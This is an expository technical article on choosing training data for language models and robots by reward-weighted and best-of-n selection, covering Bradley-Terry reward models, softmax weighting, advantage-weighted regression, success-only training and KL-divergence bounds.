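# Reward-weighted and best-of-n selection of training data in preference learning

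## Preferences, reward models and critics

Reward-weighted selection and best-of-n selection are two ways of choosing training data for a machine-learning model. In both, a model produces several candidate outputs for the same input, and a learned scoring function rates them. Reward-weighted selection gives each output a training weight that rises with its score, while best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n candidates. Developers of language models use both methods to train models to give answers that people prefer, and robotics researchers use similar methods to choose among a robot's possible actions.

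Much of the appeal of these methods is their simplicity, since once the candidates are scored, the rest is ordinary supervised training. But the scores are estimates. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because the scoring function overrates it, and the training step handles both cases the same way. The harm this does depends first on where the scores come from.

### From comparisons to scores

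A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible completion y. In reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, this distribution is called a policy. The base policy, π0, is the model that generates the candidate completions before any selection.

Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers collect preference data. They show an annotator two completions of one prompt and record which one the annotator prefers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) that relative judgements are often easier to obtain than calibrated grades, from both people and AI judges.

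The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p and assumes that a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's reward, turns this into

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model therefore predicts that annotators will sometimes contradict one another, mostly when the rewards are close.

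The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can also have its own constant added to its rewards, which appears as a term c(x) in the theorems of Pukdee and colleagues. This constant doesn't affect how a developer ranks candidates for a single prompt, but it matters when someone compares the score of a poem with the score of a piece of tax advice, because the comparisons don't determine the offset between them.

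Even within one set of items, the comparisons determine the fitted scores, up to a constant, only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates this classical condition for reward modelling. An item that has never lost violates the condition, and its best-fitting score is infinite.

Human preferences also violate the model's assumptions. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. A single score per answer cannot reproduce such a cycle. When annotators have different tastes, pairwise choices alone do not identify the mix of preferences behind them, and researchers need rankings of three or more answers to recover it.

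### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that predicts these rewards from text. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, starts from a language model and adds a small linear layer. The layer reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs one number, the score r̂(x, y). For each recorded pair, with chosen completion y_c and rejected completion y_r, the loss is

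−log σ(r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r)).

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence on the parameter updates. Minimising the average loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the parameters that make the annotators' choices most probable. It is also logistic regression on score differences. Most developers make only one pass through the data because reward models overfit quickly.

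*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Its score r̂ can differ from the true reward r, the quality the developer wants, because the data are finite and because annotators' choices can themselves depart from r. More data would reduce the error from finite data, but would only make the reward model reproduce the annotators' departures from r more faithfully. Lambert observes that average users often like longer answers, which feel more thorough on a quick reading, and that training on such preferences tends to make models verbose. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, filter their preference pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model does not rely on those features.

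### Value functions and advantages

A reward model judges a finished output. A robot, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions before anyone can say whether the task succeeded, and its designers need estimates along the way. Reinforcement learning describes the situation at each moment as a state s and the robot's choice as an action a. The value function V(s) is the total future reward that the robot can expect from s if it carries on with its current policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the robot first takes action a. The advantage is the difference between them:

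A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose a gripper reaches for either the handle or the rim of a cup with equal probability. Grasping the handle succeeds 80% of the time and grasping the rim 40%. With a reward of 1 for success, the value V is 0.6, so the handle's advantage is +0.2 and the rim's is −0.2.

Text generation fits the same frame. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which only appends that token to the text. No reward is given, so developers have to construct one from data, in the form of a reward model.

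Reward models and value functions also have different training targets. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while a value function learns by regression on the rewards that followed each state, typically in runs of the current policy. The value function therefore predicts the rewards of one particular policy and becomes outdated as the policy changes, but observed rewards fix its absolute level, which comparisons cannot do.

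In preference tuning, the reward model often also serves as the critic, because developers usually treat an entire completion as a single action that ends the episode. Q(x, y) is then the reward of y, V(x) is the average reward of the policy's completions for prompt x, and the advantage is the reward minus that average. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary per-prompt constant c(x) from the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a widely used algorithm, estimates the average from the rewards of the other candidates for the same prompt, so it needs no separate value function.

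Selection needs only a way to rank candidates for the same situation, and all of these estimates provide one. A state-value function can too, by scoring the state each action leads to. Reinforcement-learning texts usually reserve "critic" for a learned value function, but here it means any learned estimate that ranks candidates, including a reward model.

### Imitating the chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning follows selection and trains a model to reproduce a set of example completions. For each example, training raises the sum of log π(y_t | x, y_<t) over the tokens of the completion, where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the tokens before it. This is maximum likelihood again, now for the policy. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning, with states and actions in place of prompts and tokens. The formula contains no score, so training makes every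 example in the dataset more likely, regardless of its quality.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far such training moves a model. For a new distribution P and a base policy Q, it is the sum over all outputs of P log(P/Q), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the base policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. If it always gives the first answer, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Swapping P and Q can change the result, which becomes about 0.22 nats in the first case.

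Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence of the model from the data distribution. Lambert shows that the loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. With enough examples and a flexible enough network, the model therefore approaches whatever distribution the selection step produced. To a first approximation, what a model learns from selected data is determined by how selection changed the base policy's distribution.

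### The loop

Developers pick a set of prompts, draw n completions for each from the base policy, score them with the critic, select or weight them, and fine-tune the model on the result. They may then repeat the process with the new model as the base policy. Practitioners call this rejection sampling when the selection step keeps the top-scoring completions. Lambert's chapter *Rejection Sampling*, in the same book, describes it as widely used but poorly documented, and works through a toy example with five prompts and four completions each.

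| Prompt | Scores of the four completions | Kept: best per prompt | Kept: best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep five examples, but the overall ranking takes two from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. It also compares scores across prompts, which is unreliable because the Bradley-Terry model leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Prompt 5 may have worse answers or only a lower constant. As a control for any such experiment, Lambert recommends training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen completions. If the model trained on the selected data does no better, the critic or the candidates carried no useful signal.

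Developers can use reward scores to select training data in several ways. Softmax weighting keeps every candidate and gives each a training weight proportional to exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the candidate's estimated reward and the temperature β sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Best-of-n training keeps only the highest-scoring of n candidates. Developers can also use the ranking to build new preference pairs, with the best of n as the chosen response. Pukdee and colleagues distinguish two common choices for the rejected response, either a random one of the remaining candidates or the worst of them. These pairs can train another reward model, or train the language model directly through methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model.

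### Selection at answer time

Best-of-n also works without any training. A deployed system can draw n answers to a user's question, score them and show only the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model unchanged but requires n generations for every question. Training on selected data does the extra generation in advance and changes the model's weights, so it affects all prompts, including those for which nobody drew or scored candidates.

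Training on selected answers can also spread a reward model's errors. Suppose that the reward model overrates a confident tone. With answer-time selection, the system can show only the most confident of n answers that the base policy wrote, and the effect ends when someone turns selection off. A model trained on the selected answers may sound more confident everywhere, and a second round of selection starts from that model. Training can also weaken the effect, since the model imitates the selected answers imperfectly and no critic checks its individual answers afterwards. Findings about answer-time selection are therefore good evidence about what the critic prefers, but weaker evidence about what a trained model will do.

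*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of training a model to match best-of-n, even if the match is perfect, makes it only as good as best-of-n sampling from the base policy. Developers can repeat the round to improve the model further. Alternatively, they can keep using best-of-n at answer time and train the model to produce good sets of candidates, which teaches it to mix its best responses with more varied ones.

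### Use in published pipelines

Developers routinely select training data during the post-training of language models, the stages that follow pretraining on general text. According to Lambert, DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples for its reasoning model R1 by rejection sampling from a model that had nearly finished reinforcement learning. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the model's reinforcement-learning phase is based partly on improved versions of BOND, a method that trains a model to match its own best-of-n distribution.

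Some pipelines select training data with a checker instead of a learned critic. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for physical-world agents, samples four reasoning traces per question, requires the final answer to pass a verifiable reward, and then retrains from a clean pretraining checkpoint. *WHALE* (2026) trains on the attempts that a verifier accepts and updates the model before collecting each new batch. A checker with a known answer can still accept a lucky guess, but it is much less likely to overrate the responses it selects than a model of human preferences is.

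Meta's pipeline for social chat characters uses a reward model trained on preferences to select training data. Nie and colleagues generate k responses to each prompt from user traffic, keep the one with the highest reward-model score if it clears a preset threshold, and rebuild the dataset with every model update. They trained 15 versions of the chat model this way, each with supervised fine-tuning on the selected responses, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The pipeline differs from the standard loop in that the candidates come partly from larger models, with 405 billion parameters compared with 70 billion for the production model, so the trained model imitates responses that it might not have written itself. Using one threshold for all prompts also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not by itself guarantee.

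## Weighting examples by a softmax of their scores

The exponential in softmax weighting follows from maximizing a policy's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

### Deriving the weights

For a single prompt x, the request is to maximise

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

over all policies π. The first term is the average score of the policy's completions, and the second charges β points of score for every nat of divergence from the base policy. The solution is

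π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the base policy's completions and makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for r̂ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. Researchers call π* an exponential tilt of the base policy. A developer could instead fix a limit on the divergence and maximise the score within it. As Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain, this leads to the same family of solutions, with β set by the limit.

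The formula describes a distribution, and a developer still has to train a model to match it. Maximum likelihood would do this given samples from π*, but only samples from π0 are available. Weighting corrects for the difference, because an average over π* equals an average over π0 in which each completion counts exp(r̂/β)/Z(x) times. With n candidates, the loss is

−Σ w_i log π_θ(y_i | x), with w_i = exp(r̂_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j/β),

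where π_θ is the model in training. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a number in front of each example. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the arbitrary constant c(x) in Bradley-Terry scores has no effect on the weights.

### What the temperature does

Suppose that four completions of one prompt score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives their weights at three temperatures. The effective sample size, 1/Σ w_i², is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be about as noisy as the weighted average. It is 4 when the weights are equal and 1 when one example has all the weight.

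| β | Weights | Effective sample size | Weighted average score | KL from equal weights (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17, 0.21, 0.27, 0.35 | 3.7 | 1.81 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 2.1 | 2.49 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 1.0 | 2.98 | 1.29 |

At β = 0.25, the developer generates four completions but effectively trains on little more than one. As the temperature β approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n. Lowering β also has diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 0.25 adds about half a point to the score but nearly triples the divergence.

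Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an exact relation between the two quantities. The average score under π* exceeds the average under π0 by

β × [KL(π* ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π*)].

The proof starts from the formula for π*, which gives log(π*/π0) = r̂/β − log Z. Averaging this over π* gives the first divergence, and averaging it over π0 gives minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first removes log Z and leaves the difference in average scores, divided by β. In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.44 and 0.55, and the average score rises by 0.99, from 1.5 to 2.49. When scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the gain is σ√(2·KL), so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. These gains are in the critic's score, and the relation holds even if the critic is wrong.

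Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrite the gain as the covariance between the score and the normalised weight under the base policy. A developer can therefore estimate the gain from the base policy's scored completions before training anything. The estimate assumes an exact match to π*, which a fine-tuned model only approaches.

### From expectation-maximisation to advantage weighting

Training on reward-weighted examples predates language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They gave conditions under which it is guaranteed to raise the average reward even when it changes the parameters a great deal, whereas gradient ascent is guaranteed to do so only for small steps. Their proof maps the procedure onto the two alternating steps of expectation-maximisation. One step weights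 each sampled action in proportion to its reward, and the other fits the policy to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood. Because the weights use the rewards directly, without an exponential, the rewards must be positive.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the method to robot arms. Their reward was the negative of a squared motor effort, which has no lower bound. Adding a constant could not make it positive everywhere, so they passed it through an exponential. Their policy was a normal distribution centred on a linear function of the state, which reduced the fitting step to weighted linear regression and gave the method its name. The algorithm also re-estimated the temperature in each round, which made learning four times as fast in a one-dimensional test problem. On a simulated arm with three joints,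 about two hours of real-time training produced motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A simulated seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and tracked its targets nearly as well, though its commands were further from optimal.

Peters and Schaal required that the transformed reward keep the same optimal policy. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that transformations of this kind can change it. This can happen, for example, when rewards are random. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while B gives 0 or 1.8 with equal probability, for an average of 0.9. At β = 1, weighting by the exponential of observed rewards gives A an average weight of 2.72 and B an average weight of 3.52, which favours the worse action. Weights proportional to reward would favour A. The problem doesn't arise in this form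 when a reward model gives each completion one fixed score, because the exponential then preserves the ranking.

Štrupl and colleagues prove that when rewards are already positive, the method converges to an optimal policy without transforming them. Each round multiplies an action's probability by Q(s, a)/V(s), and a state's value rises whenever Q differs among the actions the policy takes there. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, so it doesn't guarantee convergence for a neural network.

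Reward-weighted regression did poorly with neural networks. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) also derived their weights from a limit on KL divergence, but they measured improvement over the policy that collected the data. This replaces the total reward in the exponent with the advantage A, so each action gets a weight of exp(A/β). They also trained on a buffer of recent data from several earlier policies, whereas reward-weighted regression normally discards its data after one update. On a simulated four-legged walker, the new method had an average return of 5,067, compared with 181 for reward-weighted regression. On a simulated humanoid the figures were 4,996 and 509, although soft actor-critic, a more complex algorithm, reached 8,048. Performance was clearly worse without the older data or without the value subtracted to compute the advantage. Some weights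 still grew large enough to destabilise training, so they capped them.

The same loss works without collecting new data. Peng and colleagues trained policies on fixed datasets of one million time steps recorded from other policies, and the trained policies matched or outperformed the ones that had produced the data. They describe this use as behaviour cloning with advantage weights. Later offline methods kept the weighted loss and mainly changed how the critic learns. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) groups two of them, AWAC and CRR, as methods that put advantage-based weights in the policy loss. A third, implicit Q-learning (IQL), fits its value function by expectile regression, an asymmetric form of least squares that can estimate the value of a state's better actions from the recorded ones.

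### Weights within and across prompts

Subtracting V(s) could make such a difference because the loss that Peng and colleagues minimise leaves out Z. Dividing by Z would cancel V(s), which is constant for a single state or prompt. Language-model developers face the same choice when they decide whether to normalise the weights within each prompt or across a batch.

Suppose one prompt's answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3 and another's score 5, 6, 7 and 8. Normalising within each prompt gives both the same four weights. Normalising across the batch at β = 1 gives the second prompt e⁵, or about 148, times the total weight of the first, so the first supplies less than 1% of the training signal. If the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons, the offset of 5 may mean nothing. In robot control the offset reflects a real difference between states, but it still misdirects training because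 a mediocre action in a favourable state gets more weight than the best action in a difficult one.

Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the offset but leaves the spread. Scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 have a total weight of 7.0 at β = 1, compared with 4 for four answers that all score zero. Doubling the spread raises the total to 23. Advantage weighting therefore concentrates training on the prompts whose candidates' scores differ widely. This is useful when the differences are real, but a critic that is noisy on some prompts will produce the same pattern.

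Normalising the weights within each prompt avoids both effects, but it gives a prompt with four bad answers as much influence as one with four good answers. If all four answers score the same, they get equal weights and the model trains on its own output, which on average leaves it unchanged.

### Training on successes only

When outputs pass or fail, with scores of 1 and 0, softmax weighting gives each success exp(1/β) times the weight of a failure. The ratio is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the failures' share of the weight goes to zero, and the target becomes the base policy's distribution of successful outputs. Weights proportional to reward, as in Dayan and Hinton's version, give this target without needing a small β, because failures have a weight of zero.

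Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that training on successes maximises a first-order estimate of improvement subject to a limit on chi-squared divergence, which is the variance, under the base policy, of the ratio of new to old probabilities. The data determine the limit, so there is no temperature to tune. In a one-step problem, the relative gain in the success rate equals the variance of the success probability across actions, divided by the square of its mean.

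Imitating only the successful examples can improve a policy very little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the base policy chooses them equally often. The better action therefore makes up only 50.5% of the successes. Imitating them raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action. More data would not help, because most successes of either action are due to luck.

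This example depends on random outcomes. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same text, the target distribution contains only passing completions, and a model that matched it exactly would always pass. Trained models fall short because their training data contains few successes on hard prompts and they have to generalise to new prompts. Human approval is closer to the two-action case, since a second annotator may reject what the first accepted.

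Success-only training also raises the probability of rare actions slowly. It multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, which is at most 1/V, so at a success rate of 50% no action's probability can more than double in one round. Russo compares fixed-size limits on chi-squared and KL divergence. For an action with a small initial probability δ, the highest probability allowed scales as √δ under the chi-squared limit and as 1/log(1/δ) under the KL limit, which shrinks much more slowly as δ falls. Exponential weighting corresponds to the KL limit, so it can shift the policy much further towards actions the base policy rarely takes.

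Developers with graded rewards sometimes set a threshold and count any reward above it as a success. Russo tests this on a simulated choice among 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. One action reliably earns about 0.9. The others average 0.5, with many outcomes near 0 and near 1. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable action and improve the policy far more than weighting by the reward itself. Very high thresholds leave the policy worse than it started, because the volatile actions' lucky outcomes exceed them more often than the reliable action's do. The rewards contain no measurement error, so the threshold alone causes the damage.

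### The same target with different prompt weights

Success-only training is closely related to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which multiplies the log-probability gradient of each sampled output by its reward. Russo shows that one gradient step on fresh successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step on the success rate. For a single prompt with pass rate p, the success-only step is longer by a factor of 1/p. With many prompts, this factor changes how much the model learns from each one.

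*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces an algorithm called MaxRL. REINFORCE maximises the average pass rate, while MaxRL aims to maximise the average logarithm of the pass rate. For a prompt with pass rate p, the gradient of log p is the average log-probability gradient over successful outputs, so MaxRL only needs to change REINFORCE's divisor from the number of samples to the number of successes. If 2 of 16 completions pass on a hard prompt and 12 of 16 pass on an easy one, REINFORCE gives every success a weight of 1, and the easy prompt has six times the influence. MaxRL gives each success a weight of 8 on the hard prompt and 1.33 on the easy one, so the two prompts have equal influence.

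Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use this view to put pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under one likelihood loss, an approach they call unified training. In their account, MaxRL and REINFORCE both fit the distribution of successful completions for each prompt and differ only in how often each prompt effectively appears. The table applies their formulas and includes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation.

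| Method | Weight on a prompt with pass rate p | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| GRPO | √(p/(1 − p)) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | 1 − (1 − p)^16 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MaxRL, unlimited samples | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The MaxRL weight is the chance that at least one sample passes, because a prompt with no successes contributes nothing. Drawing more samples therefore changes what MaxRL optimises by giving harder prompts more weight, whereas in REINFORCE it only makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

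The extra weight on hard prompts helped in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments. On procedurally generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed a REINFORCE variant with 128. They also trained a 360-million-parameter model on repeated passes through a fixed set of grade-school maths problems. MaxRL improved more slowly than the alternatives at first, but overtook them after about 30 passes and finished higher. With larger Qwen3 models, it matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks. It also raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts, which GRPO tended to reduce.

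Song and colleagues found more mixed results when they compared MaxRL with REINFORCE. They trained a 760-million-parameter model on maths while mixing in varying amounts of general text. MaxRL solved more problems in all six settings when allowed 32 attempts, for example 69.6% against 67.7% with 2% general text. REINFORCE had better single-attempt accuracy in four of the six. It also kept a lower loss on held-out general text and scored higher on science questions in every setting. Giving hard prompts more weight seems to broaden the range of problems the model can solve, but also to make it lose some of what it already knew.

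*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian et al., 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards. It treats every possible threshold as a pass mark and averages the logarithm of the pass rate over all of them, which avoids choosing a single threshold.

### Unsampled outputs and negative examples

All of these methods reweight the base policy's own outputs, so if π0 gives a completion zero probability, π* does too. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 6% chance of appearing among 64 candidates. Choosing among n candidates can raise an output's share of the training data to at most n times its original probability, whatever the weights. Coverage, the probability that the base policy gives to the outputs a better policy would produce, therefore limits how much one round of training can improve the policy. Training can still raise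 the probability of an unsampled answer by generalising from other prompts, but the weights don't control that.

Further rounds help if the useful outputs become more common each time. Russo warns that success-only training does not force exploration, so progress can stall once the policy settles on a narrow set of outputs. Developers can also add candidates from other sources. Song and colleagues show that the likelihood loss works with successes from any generator, and the model then learns that generator's successful outputs.

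Zhang and colleagues cite the restriction to recorded actions as a reason to abandon weighted regression in robot control. Peng and colleagues consider it an advantage, because a value function is least reliable on actions missing from its training data. Both points are valid, and the better choice depends on how good the recorded actions are and how reliable the value function is on other actions.

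Softmax weights also cannot mark an output as bad, because they are never negative. Every term in the loss pushes up the probability of its example, and a bad output loses probability only indirectly, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a model gives four answers a probability of 25% each, A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and a developer samples A and C. Training on A alone lowers the model's internal score for B, which is correct, as much as its scores for C and D. If A instead gets a weight of +0.5 and C a weight of −0.5, the update raises A's score, lowers C's, and leaves the scores of B and D unchanged.

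The practical version of MaxRL uses weights of this kind and gives each failure a small negative weight. With fresh samples from the current policy, the negative weights don't change the average direction of the update, because the log-probability gradient averages to zero over a policy's own outputs. Over many samples, training on successes alone would push B back up whenever B was drawn. Negative examples help in this setting by reducing noise, and Tajwar and colleagues find that they help most when samples are few.

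Song and colleagues provide a rough check, because their trainer gives failures a weight of zero, while the standard MaxRL implementation uses negative weights. Without any general text in the training mix, their trainer reached 24.8% on maths and MaxRL reached 24.2%. Loss on held-out general text rose by 0.074 nats per token with their trainer and by 0.047 with MaxRL. The two systems also differed in how old their training samples were, so these results can't isolate the effect of the negative weights, but they suggest that a model can learn a checkable task about as well from successes alone.

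The case for negative examples is stronger when developers reuse a fixed dataset for many updates. The averaging argument then fails because the samples no longer come from the current policy, and training may never directly correct a common mistake in the data. But negative weights are riskier here. The log-probability of an output has no lower bound, so a loss with a fixed negative weight can keep falling. As it falls, the model suppresses that output, and the freed probability may go to something worse.

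Losses on pairs, such as DPO, limit this by comparing a preferred output with a rejected one, with a gradient that shrinks once the gap between them is large. Zhang and colleagues apply such a loss to robot control. For each recorded state, they sample several actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and draw one with probability proportional to an exponential of its Q-value. They pair it with the recorded action and label the one with the higher Q-value as preferred. Because the Q-function may rank a pair wrongly, they include in the loss a small chance that each label is reversed, which keeps the policy from becoming too confident in any single comparison. On standard offline benchmarks, the method was competitive with or better than earlier ones, with the clearest gains on tasks where rewards are rare.

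## Training on the best of n samples

Best-of-n training keeps only the highest-scoring of n completions, which is simpler than weighting them by reward. The selected completions follow a precisely defined distribution, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it. Most of the theory comes from work on selecting answers at inference time, and it describes a distribution that a trained model only approximates.

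### The distribution of the winners

For a single prompt, let F(y) be the share of the base policy's output that scores no higher than y. F is 0.5 for a median completion and 0.99 for one at the 99th percentile. If no completion is likely enough to turn up twice among the candidates, the probability of y among the winners is

π_n(y | x) ≈ n · F(y)^(n−1) · π0(y | x).

The factor n counts the draws in which y could appear, and F^(n−1) is the chance that the other n − 1 draws all score lower. At n = 16, the best possible completion becomes 16 times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and the median completion becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. A completion becomes more likely only if its F exceeds n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.83 at n = 16.

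| n | Share of outputs that gain probability | Win rate against the base policy | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 37% | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 17% | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 6% | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2% | 99.6% | 4.55 |

The win rate is the probability that the selected completion outscores a new sample from the base policy. All n + 1 completions are equally likely to score highest, so the new sample wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and the selected completion with probability n/(n + 1). The scores come from the critic, so a 94% win rate doesn't measure whether people would agree with it.

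The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base policy is the average of log(n · F^(n−1)) over the selected samples, where F is the fraction of base-policy samples with a lower reward. The average of log F over the selected samples is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Each doubling of n therefore adds at most 0.69 nats, while the share of comparisons that the selected sample loses to a single base-policy sample falls by nearly half.

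### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Many papers used this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, so the good one has probability 1 − 2^(−n). At n = 16 the true divergence is 0.69 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. The true value cannot exceed log 2, because the good output's probability can at most double, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

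The error comes from drawing the same completion more than once. A completion with base probability p cannot become more than 1/p times as likely, however large n is. The exact probability that y is selected is F^n − F₋^n, where F₋ is the share of outputs that score strictly lower than y. The two expressions agree when duplicates are rare. If no completion has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005 nats.

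Long answers easily meet this condition, but short ones often don't. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already a loose bound at n of about 20. Their proposed estimate, which also uses the base policy's probability for the winning answer, tracked the true divergence much more closely. A developer who plots reward against the formula will overstate how far selection has moved the model on such prompts. The win rate formula n/(n + 1) also gives an upper bound, because ties count as half a win. In the two-output example, the actual win rate never exceeds 75%.

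### Ranks in place of scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or passing all of them through any increasing function, doesn't change which sample is selected. With softmax weighting at a fixed temperature, either change would generally change the weights.

Best-of-n is nevertheless equivalent to softmax weighting with a different score. Since n · F^(n−1) equals n · exp((n − 1) log F), the score is log F and the temperature is 1/(n − 1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this score favors avoiding bad outputs over finding exceptional ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises log F by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the very top. They conjecture that this property, along with best-of-n's insensitivity to the scale of the rewards, makes it harder to exploit a reward model's flaws. This is plausible when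 a few scores are absurdly high, since they could dominate a batch under softmax weighting of the raw rewards. But neither property helps when an overrated answer ranks first, because best-of-n selects it whatever its margin.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that a softmax tilt with F itself as the score gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of this optimum at n = 2 and closer at larger n. A softmax tilt with the raw scores instead maximizes the average score for a given divergence. If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats and raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations. The raw-score tilt with the same divergence raises it by 1.92 standard deviations, but wins 91% of comparisons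 with the base policy, compared with 94% for best-of-16.

The choice between best-of-n and reward weighting depends on whether the size of a score difference is meaningful. Gui and colleagues argue that preference judgements provide only an ordering, which makes win rate the natural goal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the size of the gaps can also be inferred from how often annotators disagree, and best-of-n discards that information. It selects the top answer whether four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3 or 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03, though in the second case the choice may be mostly noise. A softmax at β = 1 would weight the answers in the second case almost equally.

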